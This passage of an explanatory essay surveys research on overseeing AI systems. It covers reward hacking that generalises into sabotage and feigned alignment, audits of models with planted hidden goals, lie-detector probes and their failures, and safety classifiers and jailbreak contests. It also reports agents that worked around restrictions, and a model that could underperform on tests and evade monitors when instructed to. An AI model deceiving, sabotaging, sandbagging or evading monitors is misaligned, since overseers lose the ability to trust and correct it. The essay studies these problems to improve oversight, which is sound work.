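Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, provides some evidence on how rewards shape motives. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in programming environments that Anthropic had used for real training and knew to be open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking.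 It also began to misbehave on unrelated tasks, where it pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, and tried to sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent carrying out tasks with software tools.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also treats overoptimisation as a possible route to such wider misbehaviour. It argues that strong optimisation pushes a model towards changes in behaviour that the evaluator's score does not reflect. In Anthropic's environments, the tests checked only whether a program passed, not how.

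The study does not directly support the objection, because its rewards were wrong. A correct evaluator would have given the cheating programs low scores, and when the researchers prevented the cheating, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. This is a good argument for better evaluators. The researchers had also told the model how to cheat, so the study does not show how often a model would learn to cheat without being told how.

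In some runs of the same study, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated and earned the rewards, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The same kind of behaviour was rewarded as before, but the new instructions changed how the model generalised from those rewards. If wrong rewards can lead to quite different dispositions depending on the context, correct rewards presumably can too. The result also suggests that developers can influence a model's motives by means other than the reward.

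One reply to the objection is that motives matter only if they lead to harmful behaviour, which a correct evaluator would recognise. The developer could keep the evaluator running as a safety classifier after training, so that it blocks the third model's sabotage whatever the motive. This reply is strong if the evaluator is correct about everything the model might do. In practice, the evaluator would be correct about most things, and a model with bad motives would look for the cases it gets wrong.

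Developers could also train the model in many situations where it could cheat without an ordinary reviewer noticing, and use a reliable evaluator to penalise it each time it cheats. A model that optimises only for a high score will then at least learn not to cheat in situations like those. It could still cheat in a situation that it can distinguish from all of them.

Leike proposes checking a model's claims against each other. The model should give consistent answers when someone rephrases a question, its behaviour should match its explanations, and its claims should match what researchers can see of its internal workings. To pass every check, a model would have to be either honest or an extremely consistent liar. Each added check makes such consistent lying harder, and the aim is to make it too hard for the best current models. The experiments with lie detectors suggest keeping some of these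 checks out of training, since a model rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it without becoming more honest.

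## Tests on models with known hidden faults

Researchers cannot measure how often lie detectors and consistency checks catch dishonest models if they don't know which models are dishonest. They therefore build a fault into a model and test whether an evaluator or investigator can find it. Because they know the fault is there, they can count the misses. They can also count false alarms if they include models without the fault.

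### Searching for a planted fault

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases that reward models are known to have, and then to conceal this aim. Reinforcement learning against a flawed evaluator might produce a model like this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

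An exercise like this needs skilled people and works only once, because afterwards the participants know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead and built 56 faulty models for it to examine. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing reward functions that are easy to cheat. Each behaviour came in four versions, which combined two ways of teaching it (sample conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess. The more effective way of preventing confessions also used earlier confessions as examples of what not to write.

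The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the faulty model and use one extra tool, and then it made ten guesses about the fault. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right, which is generous, since a real auditor would not know which of the ten to believe.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many different openings, which the faulty model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the model's activations helped less. One that pushed the activations towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often reported faults they did not have.

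The tools' success rate depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model, which had learned its fault from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% for the hardest kind, which had learned its fault from conversations and had the stronger training. On the hardest kind, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone. A detection rate measured on one kind of planted fault is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another, and nobody knows which kind is most like the faults that future models will have.

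Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Some models were trained to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. Chatting with them rarely revealed this, but when one tool had the models write the user's side of the conversation, they wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator found the fault in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The tool worked because the models reproduced the data that had taught them the fault. A fault that emerged gradually during ordinary training might leave no such clue. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite evidence that such narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations.

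### Detectors that read activations

An audit tests for a general tendency, whereas a lie detector could check individual verdicts by reading the evaluator's activations as it judges a program. The advantage is that the detector only has to determine whether the verdict differs from the evaluator's internal assessment, not whether the program is safe. It cannot catch a wrong verdict that matches this assessment.

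The best-known detector of this kind comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. They instructed a model to be either honest or dishonest, gave it true statements of scientific fact, and trained a probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found that the published code set the probe's threshold incorrectly. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

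Even if the original figure were correct, human reviewers would have a lot of work. If 100 of 100,000 verdicts are lies, the detector would catch 96 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten flagged verdicts would be a lie. With the corrected figure, it would also miss 27 of the 100 lies.

### When is a false statement a lie?

These rates are only informative if the test examples really are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Chughtai also worked on the 2025 probe. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome.

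A model that misleads people does not necessarily have a strategy for doing so. A stick insect fools predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably producing a learned response. In one experiment, a model that summarised loan applications earned rewards for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This fooled the monitor, but the model may have acquired the habit without representing what the monitor would believe.

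Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying or acting. Many test cases give the model a role, such as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer in that case, but added stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. A detector trained on such cases might learn to recognise acting rather than lying.

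A prompt can also change what a model believes, in which case its false statements are sincere. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. They note that questioning a model is normally a good way to find out what it believes, but may fail if the model is keeping up a lie, which is when the answer matters most.

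Even with perfect labels, a detector trained on some lies would work on others only if the lies have something in common inside the model. Interrogating people works, as far as it does, because lying tends to make them nervous. Whether lying has a similar side effect in a language model is an empirical question. Smith and colleagues compare lying in a language model to a chess program often making a certain type of attack. Each attack may come from a separate search through possible moves, with nothing inside the program representing that type of attack.

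They do not think the problem is hopeless and discuss several ways around it. One is to look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. This would include all strategic deception that involves a false statement, and examples are easier to collect, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

### Replies from later experiments

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, examined the written reasoning of seven existing families of models trained to hide something. They found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then built 13 new models. One wrote in its reasoning that the user was female, and used the feminine forms of "went" and "pleased" when translating the user's words into French. When the user asked directly, it replied that it had no information about their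 gender.

They tested four detectors on these models: a language model that read the written reasoning, two probes, and a detector that used the probabilities of the model's replies to follow-up questions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 50%. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, the three detectors that did not read the reasoning scored between 81% and 85%. On the trained liars, the same three scored between 50% and 65%, and the best was a probe trained on the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?"

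The detector that read the reasoning scored 82% on the models trained to lie, but it had an advantage because the researchers had chosen lies that were visible in the reasoning. This kind of selection is hard to avoid, since confirming that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection. The confirmed examples will therefore always be lies that some method can already find.

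*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports much better results with more data and larger probes. The researchers collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. They made about three quarters of these by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to existing conversations, with a true or false reply. Their most powerful probe is a small neural network that reads six layers of the model across the whole final exchange.

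Researchers tested the probes on AI agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task during ordinary work. After each action, they inserted a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested, and compared the probe's score when the reply was "no" with its score when the reply was "yes". On one set of tasks, given a random step from after the sabotage began and a random innocent step, the best probe ranked the first as more suspicious 98.7% of the time. The best language model that read only the agent's actions reached 97.7% but cost far more to run.

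A second test is more relevant to a deceptive evaluator. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it, and no reader could tell the lies from the honest denials by the text. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. This is the strongest published answer to the poor results Cooney and colleagues found, and it shows that activations can reveal a lie when the output cannot. But the test covered only one pair of models with a planted goal, and Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their training data as largely artificial. The sabotaging agents were also following instructions, unlike a model with its own reasons for sabotage.

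A probe can also score well by detecting something that often accompanies lying, rather than lying itself. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for this by separating truth from obedience. They asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets, so that the reply "(13)" would be correct but disobedient and "[11]" would be wrong but obedient. All but one of the earlier probes usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful, and the exception failed a different test. Many of these probes were trained on models told to be honest or dishonest, so they may have learned to detect whether the model was following instructions.

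The same weakness appeared when the model played characters such as a flat-earther. Von Klinski and colleagues, debatably, counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its normal role. When they placed true and false answers after the same role-play instruction, a detector trained with the corrected 2025 probe's method ranked a random true-false pair correctly 43.8% of the time, and the "Did you lie?" probe did so 32.8% of the time. Both results are worse than guessing.

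They then trained a simple probe on data that included instructions to give false answers, so that following instructions no longer always meant telling the truth. This probe ranked 97.6% of the role-play pairs correctly and got perfect scores on all the other tests, though they had designed its training data with those tests in mind. Better training data can therefore remove a known shortcut, but there are probably others that nobody has thought of and that cannot be removed this way. With a different model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test but ranked only 17.1% of the role-play pairs correctly. They did not test the FIBS probes.

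How serious these problems are depends on what a developer wants from the detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. One such claim would be that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. A detector that actually responds to misbehaviour in general can still be useful in the weak sense, and the FIBS results make the weak hope look quite reasonable. Developers would need something closer to the strong hope to rely on a single evaluator for work that nobody can check, and there is still little evidence for it.

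### An evaluator that might mislead

A superhuman evaluator is itself a model, so it could also lie. Burns and colleagues' plan assumes that pretrained models will be highly capable but will have no long-term goals that might lead them to deceive their developers. This assumption combines several claims:

- *A pretrained model already knows enough to judge.* Elicitation experiments support this for subjects that are common in the pretraining text. For judgements that no human has ever written down, it is an open question.
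- *Pretraining does not give the model long-term goals.* This is plausible, because pretraining only rewards predicting text. But the text contains many deceptive characters, and a model that can imitate them may give deceptive verdicts without having any goals of its own.
- *A model without such goals has no reason to deceive its developers.* This seems right for deliberate deception. It does not exclude a human simulator, which needs no motive to give false verdicts.
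- *Turning the model into an evaluator does not create such goals.* A short round of training on labels may well be harmless. However, DeepSeek's proof verifier and the "thinking" judges in Raychev and colleagues' experiments learned through reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's study of reward hacking shows that reinforcement learning with faulty rewards can produce a model that pretends to share its developers' aims.

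The last claim looks weakest, because developers who want the most accurate judge may have to train it in ways that make the assumption less likely to hold.

Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several incidents from 2026 in which AI agents escaped their test environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. These agents had been trained extensively after pretraining, so the incidents do not contradict the assumption about pretrained models, but they do suggest that extending the assumption to finished models is unsafe.

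An evaluator that wanted to mislead people could judge honestly whenever they can check its verdict, and approve programs with backdoors only when the programs are too long for anyone to review. It would then score perfectly on every test with known answers. Leike worries about relying on generalisation alone for this reason. The evaluator only has to recognise the cases that people cannot check, and a program's length might be enough to identify them.

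Models already show some ability to tell tests from real use. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written various prompts. It often named AI safety researchers or engineers for prompts from a well-known honesty test, but seldom for prompts from real users. The question may have prompted the model to suspect a test, so this result does not show that it does so unasked.

### Mistakes where the supervisor cannot see

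*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) looked for a related pattern in weak-to-strong training. A small model taught a larger one to recognise which of two answers was less harmful. In some runs, training also gave the larger model a conflicting aim, either by rewarding it for leaning towards the harmful answer or by having it learn from a second set of comparisons about helpfulness. The conflict caused it to misjudge some cases it would otherwise have got right.

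The researchers' "deception score" is the share of these new mistakes that fell on cases where the larger model, when trained on true labels, was confident of the right answer but the small model was not. If the conflict causes 100 new mistakes and 30 are on such cases, the score is 30%.

In the reward-modelling experiments, the scores were around 20% or higher, and some exceeded 50% with the weakest supervisor. They rose as the gap between the two models grew. Bootstrapping through a medium-sized model lowered the scores somewhat, but training only on correct, confident labels did not lower them.

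Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more inclined to deceive, because the scores rose faster than the share of cases that only the strong model could answer. A simpler explanation is that the supervisor's labels have little influence where its confidence is low, since a label of 50% hardly favours either answer and a conflicting aim easily outweighs it. Removing the uncertain labels would not help, because it would leave those cases with no supervision. The experiment cannot rule this explanation out, so it is not good evidence of intent to deceive.

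A developer who checks an evaluator only on cases that the supervisor understands will underestimate the damage from a conflicting aim, such as pressure to approve programs quickly. Osooli and colleagues suggest using variance in the strong model's predictions as an early warning of this kind of mistake.

### Many checks on one evaluator

Leike proposes guarding against a deceptive model by checking its claims for consistency in many ways. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* lists several checks besides those described in the previous section. Verdicts on a whole task should fit the verdicts on its parts. The model should agree with copies of itself that developers have trained on human labels with weak-to-strong methods. Its statements should obey the laws of logic and probability, and its behaviour should fit its interpretation of any written principles it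 is meant to follow.

None of these checks requires knowing the right answer, so developers could apply them to a million-line program. For example, they could give each part of the program to a separate copy of the evaluator, and prevent the copies from communicating. If one copy reports that its part saves passwords to a file, and another reports that its part sends that file to an outside server, developers would need an explanation for a verdict of "safe" on the whole program.

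A set of checks is most useful if each one catches lies that the others miss. But each added check also brings more false alarms. If an honest evaluator has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent checks, it will fail at least one about 40% of the time. Honest evaluators are likely to fail some checks because what a model appears to believe can change with the wording of a prompt.

No published experiment seems to have applied the whole set of checks to a model that is good at lying, but there is evidence on some of them. Comparing claims with behaviour would have exposed the model that denied knowing the user's gender, since its French translations showed that it knew. That lie was easy to expose because the hidden belief affected other tasks. An evaluator that lied only about one kind of backdoor might show less evidence of the lie in its other behaviour.

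The evidence on cross-examination is mixed. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) added a question about whether the model had responded truthfully, along with the reply "yes", before applying a lie detector. With Llama models, this improved detection a lot on one dataset, slightly on another and not at all on a third. With Qwen models, it made detection worse. The FIBS probes also rely on follow-up questions, but the useful evidence comes from the model's activations, whatever it replies.

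Comparing an evaluator with copies trained on human labels could even penalise an honest evaluator. If the copies have become human simulators, the comparison marks down the better evaluator, just as a test against reviewers' labels would.

Leike argues that enough checks would make consistent lying too hard. This is convincing for a liar that has to invent a separate story for every question, but a human simulator only has to answer each question as a reviewer would, and copies that cannot communicate will still follow the same rule. Checks that compare its statements with each other may therefore find little, and checks on its activations or actions are more promising. The checks also have to become harder to pass as models improve, so a set that works for one generation may fail for the next.

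Researchers could train an evaluator to approve one kind of backdoor and defend its verdicts, then apply every check to it. If the checks detected the fault, that would be encouraging, though critics could object that planted faults are easier to find. If the checks missed it, developers would have a clear reason not to rely on them against an evaluator that had learned to deceive on its own.

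## Safety classifiers in deployed systems

AI companies already run safety classifiers on live traffic. These classifiers have to be accurate, fast and cheap to run, and some users work hard to get past them. These systems provide measurements of evaluators' costs and error rates in real use.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main threat is a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject.

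1. *Write the rules.* A "constitution" lists, in ordinary language, the kinds of content that are allowed and forbidden. For example, Claude may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone purify restricted chemicals.
2. *Generate examples.* A language model without the usual safety training writes requests and answers of every kind on the list. Further steps translate and rephrase them, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
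3. *Train two classifiers.* One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as Claude writes it. The training data also include harmless texts from contractors, to reduce false alarms.

Each example's label comes from the rule used to generate it, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. Developers can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new data.

After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate crosses a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer while Claude is still writing it. But a 500-token answer gives the classifier 500 chances to raise a false alarm.

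Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant. Claude with the classifiers needed 23.7% more computing power than Claude alone.

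People who kept trying did better against the classifiers than the prepared prompts did. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past the classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. Over seven days, the 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attempt would be, because an automatic grader immediately told participants whether they had succeeded and the company did not update the classifiers during the week.

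### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the next version. It judges each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless alone. It also works in two stages. A probe reads Claude's activations as it writes, and if the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score is

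$$0.55 \times \text{probe's score} + 0.45 \times \text{classifier's score}.$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the system would allow the exchange, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a probe score that would have flagged the exchange on its own.

The probe needs very little extra computation because Claude has already computed the activations. In one example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The researchers trained the probe on its average score over 16 tokens so that a single odd token would not trigger an alarm. If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 6, the average is about −3.4, well below any likely threshold.

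Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. This supports the earlier argument that a second judge helps most when it makes different mistakes.

The table compares four designs, with the cost of the earlier design set at 100. A serious weakness is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

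| Design | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Live queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the classifiers add about 1% to the computation needed to run one of the company's larger models. The reduction in added computation is the clearest result. The summary also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures come from different systems and measurements. In the table, the earlier design flagged 0.073% of live queries, so the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate designs flagged fewer queries than the final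 one. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged in a month, including any that were actually harmful.

The evidence that the final system is harder to beat is weaker than the table may suggest. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed about 3.7 serious weaknesses. If discoveries are independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate. Cunningham and colleagues also note that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without a probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

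*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar cascade that Google DeepMind uses. According to *Exstill* (2026), the probe passes about 8% of traffic to the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the combination outperforms Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. In any cascade, however, the stronger classifier cannot catch harmful exchanges that the first stage misses. If the first stage flags 95% of harmful exchanges and the second recognises 99% of those, the system catches about 94%.

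### Classifiers that read the rules each time

A Constitutional Classifier learns its rules in training, so developers have to retrain it when the rules change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely downloadable models that instead take a written policy and the content as input, then reason about how the policy applies to classify the content. The models are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements.

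OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests two safety classifiers by having them apply several policies to each text and counting a text as correct only if every policy judgment is right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for the much larger general model gpt-5-thinking. This is a strict test, since a classifier that is right about each of ten policies 93% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

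On two public collections of texts, the new models had F1 scores of about 83% and 80%. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags. If a classifier flags 100 texts, 80 of them correctly, and misses 20 other unsafe texts, both shares are 80%, and so is F1.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than the new models. Reasoning about every text is also slow and expensive. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power, so for subjects like biology a small, fast classifier first selects the content that Safety Reasoner should examine. The new models' written reasoning can also contain invented material that does not reflect the policy, so a reviewer cannot assume that the explanation for a verdict is accurate.

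Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, built a classifier of this kind that also works as a reward model. They argue that ordinary safety classifiers make poor reward models because their probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1. A slightly unsafe answer then scores about the same as an extremely unsafe one, so reinforcement learning gets little guidance about which is better. Judges that reason before giving a verdict tend to have the opposite problem, because their probabilities vary too little.

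The model's reward depends on a score, which is the logarithm of the probability of "safe" divided by the probability of "unsafe". The model was trained on real conversations, each paired with a stricter and a more lenient version of the same rule. Suppose it gives an answer a 90% probability of being safe under the lenient rule and 60% under the strict one. The scores are then 2.20 and 0.41, and training encourages such a gap. Over many rules, the model learns to tell borderline answers from severe violations.

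Language models wrote the pairs of lenient and strict rules, but the strict rule was not always stricter. Jiang and colleagues so kept a pair only if a statistical test indicated that over 95% of the conversations that were unsafe under the lenient rule were also unsafe under the strict one. They checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and found that the strict rule was stricter in 85. The trained model had an F1 of 94.6% on one test with changing safety rules and 75.8% on another. Assistants trained with it as the reward model combined helpfulness and safety better than assistants trained by existing methods. One model can therefore serve as both safety classifier and reward model, at least when the rule and the conversation contain everything needed to reach a verdict.

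### Ten harmful actions in ten million

When harm is rare, even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's AI agents take 10 million actions a day, and one in a million is harmful. The classifier catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it would flag about 10 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed |
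|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful actions | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 9,999,990 harmless actions | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 |

The operator gets about 10 true alarms a day among 10,000 false ones. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all takes more than 100 people working eight-hour days, and each reviewer sees a true alarm about once every ten days. For half the alarms to be true, the classifier would have to flag only one harmless action in a million, a thousandth of its current rate. It also misses about one harmful action every ten days.

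Catching more harmful actions would hardly change the workload. A classifier that caught all 10 would still raise 10,000 false alarms.

### Alarms that nobody can check

When a classifier flags ordinary content, a company can hire enough reviewers to separate true alarms from false ones. Reviewers cannot do this if people cannot judge the behaviour. The operator would know that the classifier had raised 10,000 alarms, but not how many were true. It also could not estimate the false-alarm rate by reviewing a sample of alarms, as operators usually do.

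One option is to block everything the classifier flags. This requires no human judgement and stops only 0.1% of harmless actions. But an agent may need 1,000 actions to complete a task, and if false alarms are independent, 63% of such tasks would have at least one. Operators would be tempted to raise the threshold until users stopped complaining. They would also never learn which blocks were mistakes, so they could not use those mistakes to improve the classifier. Blocking makes most sense when the harm would be irreversible and a failed task matters little.

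Another option is to have a second evaluator review the alarms and dismiss the ones it considers false. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 10 true alarms and 10 false ones remain each day. If it repeats half of the first evaluator's false alarms, 5,000 false ones remain. But if the second evaluator cannot recognise a certain kind of backdoor, it would also dismiss true alarms about that kind, and the operator would see only a drop in alarms, which would look like an improvement.

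Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, recommends using several supervisors with different models, evidence or methods when testing AI agents, but warns that this takes more computing power, human effort and time. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) measured both the protection and the loss of usefulness from classifiers that screen users' requests. The best single classifier reduced the success of jailbreaks by 79.9%, and four together reduced it by 95.4%, while the loss of usefulness grew only from 9.6% to 11.5%. Adding classifiers that can each block a request reduces misses but adds false alarms, whereas letting a second evaluator overrule the first has the opposite effect.

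The operator could also reject the flagged output and require a simpler one. An agent might have to split a million-line program into short parts with a written purpose for each, or write a version that works without internet access. Lu notes that checking a narrow safety condition can be easier than solving the original task. For example, a network rule can keep a program off the internet even if nobody understands the program. But the program could still destroy local data. Some tasks may also have no simple solution, and simpler programs may be slower or do less. If training rewards outputs for being easy to check, the overseen model may learn to write programs that only look simple, much as the models studied by Wen, Zhong and colleagues learned to write wrong answers that people approved.

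These options probably work best in sequence. The second evaluator reviews every alarm, the operator blocks the outputs it confirms as unsafe, and the agent has to simplify only those. If the evaluators' errors are independent, the agent would produce about 20 simpler versions a day instead of 10,000. To check whether the second evaluator is dismissing true alarms, the operator could mix in 100 programs with planted backdoors and count how many it dismisses. The second evaluator might still do worse on backdoors the operator didn't plant.

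### Monitoring agents over long tasks

An agent that works for days may take many actions that look acceptable one by one but together do something its user would never have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes this problem in a model that the company was using internally. OpenAI's tests had not revealed how persistently the model would look for ways around restrictions. In one case, the model published results on the website GitHub although its instructions were to post them only to Slack, a workplace messaging service.

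OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives no counts and notes that the model did not necessarily repeat that misbehaviour in the replay. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It was still adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

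In this system, users decide which alarms are justified. They can do this for a question like whether the model had permission to publish something, because they know what they allowed. But if the monitor paused a session because the code might contain a backdoor, a user who could not recognise the backdoor could not tell whether the alarm was justified.

Monitoring can also leave gaps. OpenAI described an earlier monitor for its internal coding agents that showed people only the interactions that looked problematic. According to IT Brief UK, less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mostly in unusual or local setups. In the example with 10 million actions a day, 0.1% would be 10,000 actions.

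OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that OpenAI now monitors all external use of the model that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour roughly half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

But Astra is also harder to monitor. Its written reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information, and it has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in its reasoning.

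The fall in flags is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor catches 90. If Astra gets 45 flags, it may have misbehaved in 50 tasks with the monitor catching the same share, or in 100 tasks with the monitor catching half as many. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was also less likely to break safety and security restrictions, which supports the first explanation.

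Less informative reasoning is a particular problem for work that people cannot check. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading a model's reasoning as a promising way to oversee decisions that are hard to supervise directly, and as often far more effective than reading only its actions and outputs. The AI news site Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said after Astra's release that monitorability "has no good substitute now". Probes that read activations might eventually become a substitute, but the tests on models with planted faults show that these probes can still be unreliable.

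### When human review is the last safeguard

Companies also rely on people to review what AI systems do inside the company. This review was part of Google DeepMind's safety case, or structured argument, that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Google DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a misaligned model under similar oversight would need to be as good at acting secretly as the most skilled humans to do so. Tests suggested that Gemini was not.

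*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by six outside reviewers, found that Google DeepMind had not supported this assumption with worked examples or case studies. The reviewers gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single harmful change got through the company's ordinary controls without anyone having to hide it.

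Both faulty changes were accidents, so they do not show how often reviewers would catch deliberate sabotage, but they undermine the assumption that severe harm requires great skill at hiding. Engineers could presumably have understood both changes if they had looked in the right place. Human review will be even weaker as a safeguard when reviewers cannot understand the change at all. The reviewers of the safety case had little contact with Google DeepMind and did not know whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or meant it only as research.

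### Faster than people, but not shown to judge better

Most deployed classifiers judge content that a trained person could judge. A chemist could apply Anthropic's rules to any one exchange, Safety Reasoner learned to match human experts, and users can tell whether an agent ignored their instructions. Classifiers are faster and cheaper than human reviewers, who could not read all the traffic in time, but the published error rates do not show whether a classifier would be right where the best experts were wrong.

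Companies could start collecting evidence on that question by recording a classifier's verdicts on programs too complicated for anyone to review, keeping the records unchanged, and waiting to see which programs turn out to have serious flaws. If such flaws were found much more often in flagged programs than in similar ones that passed, the classifier would probably have detected something that reviewers could not. The investigators should not know the verdicts, because they might search the flagged programs harder. The study would take years and would reveal nothing about flaws that nobody ever finds.
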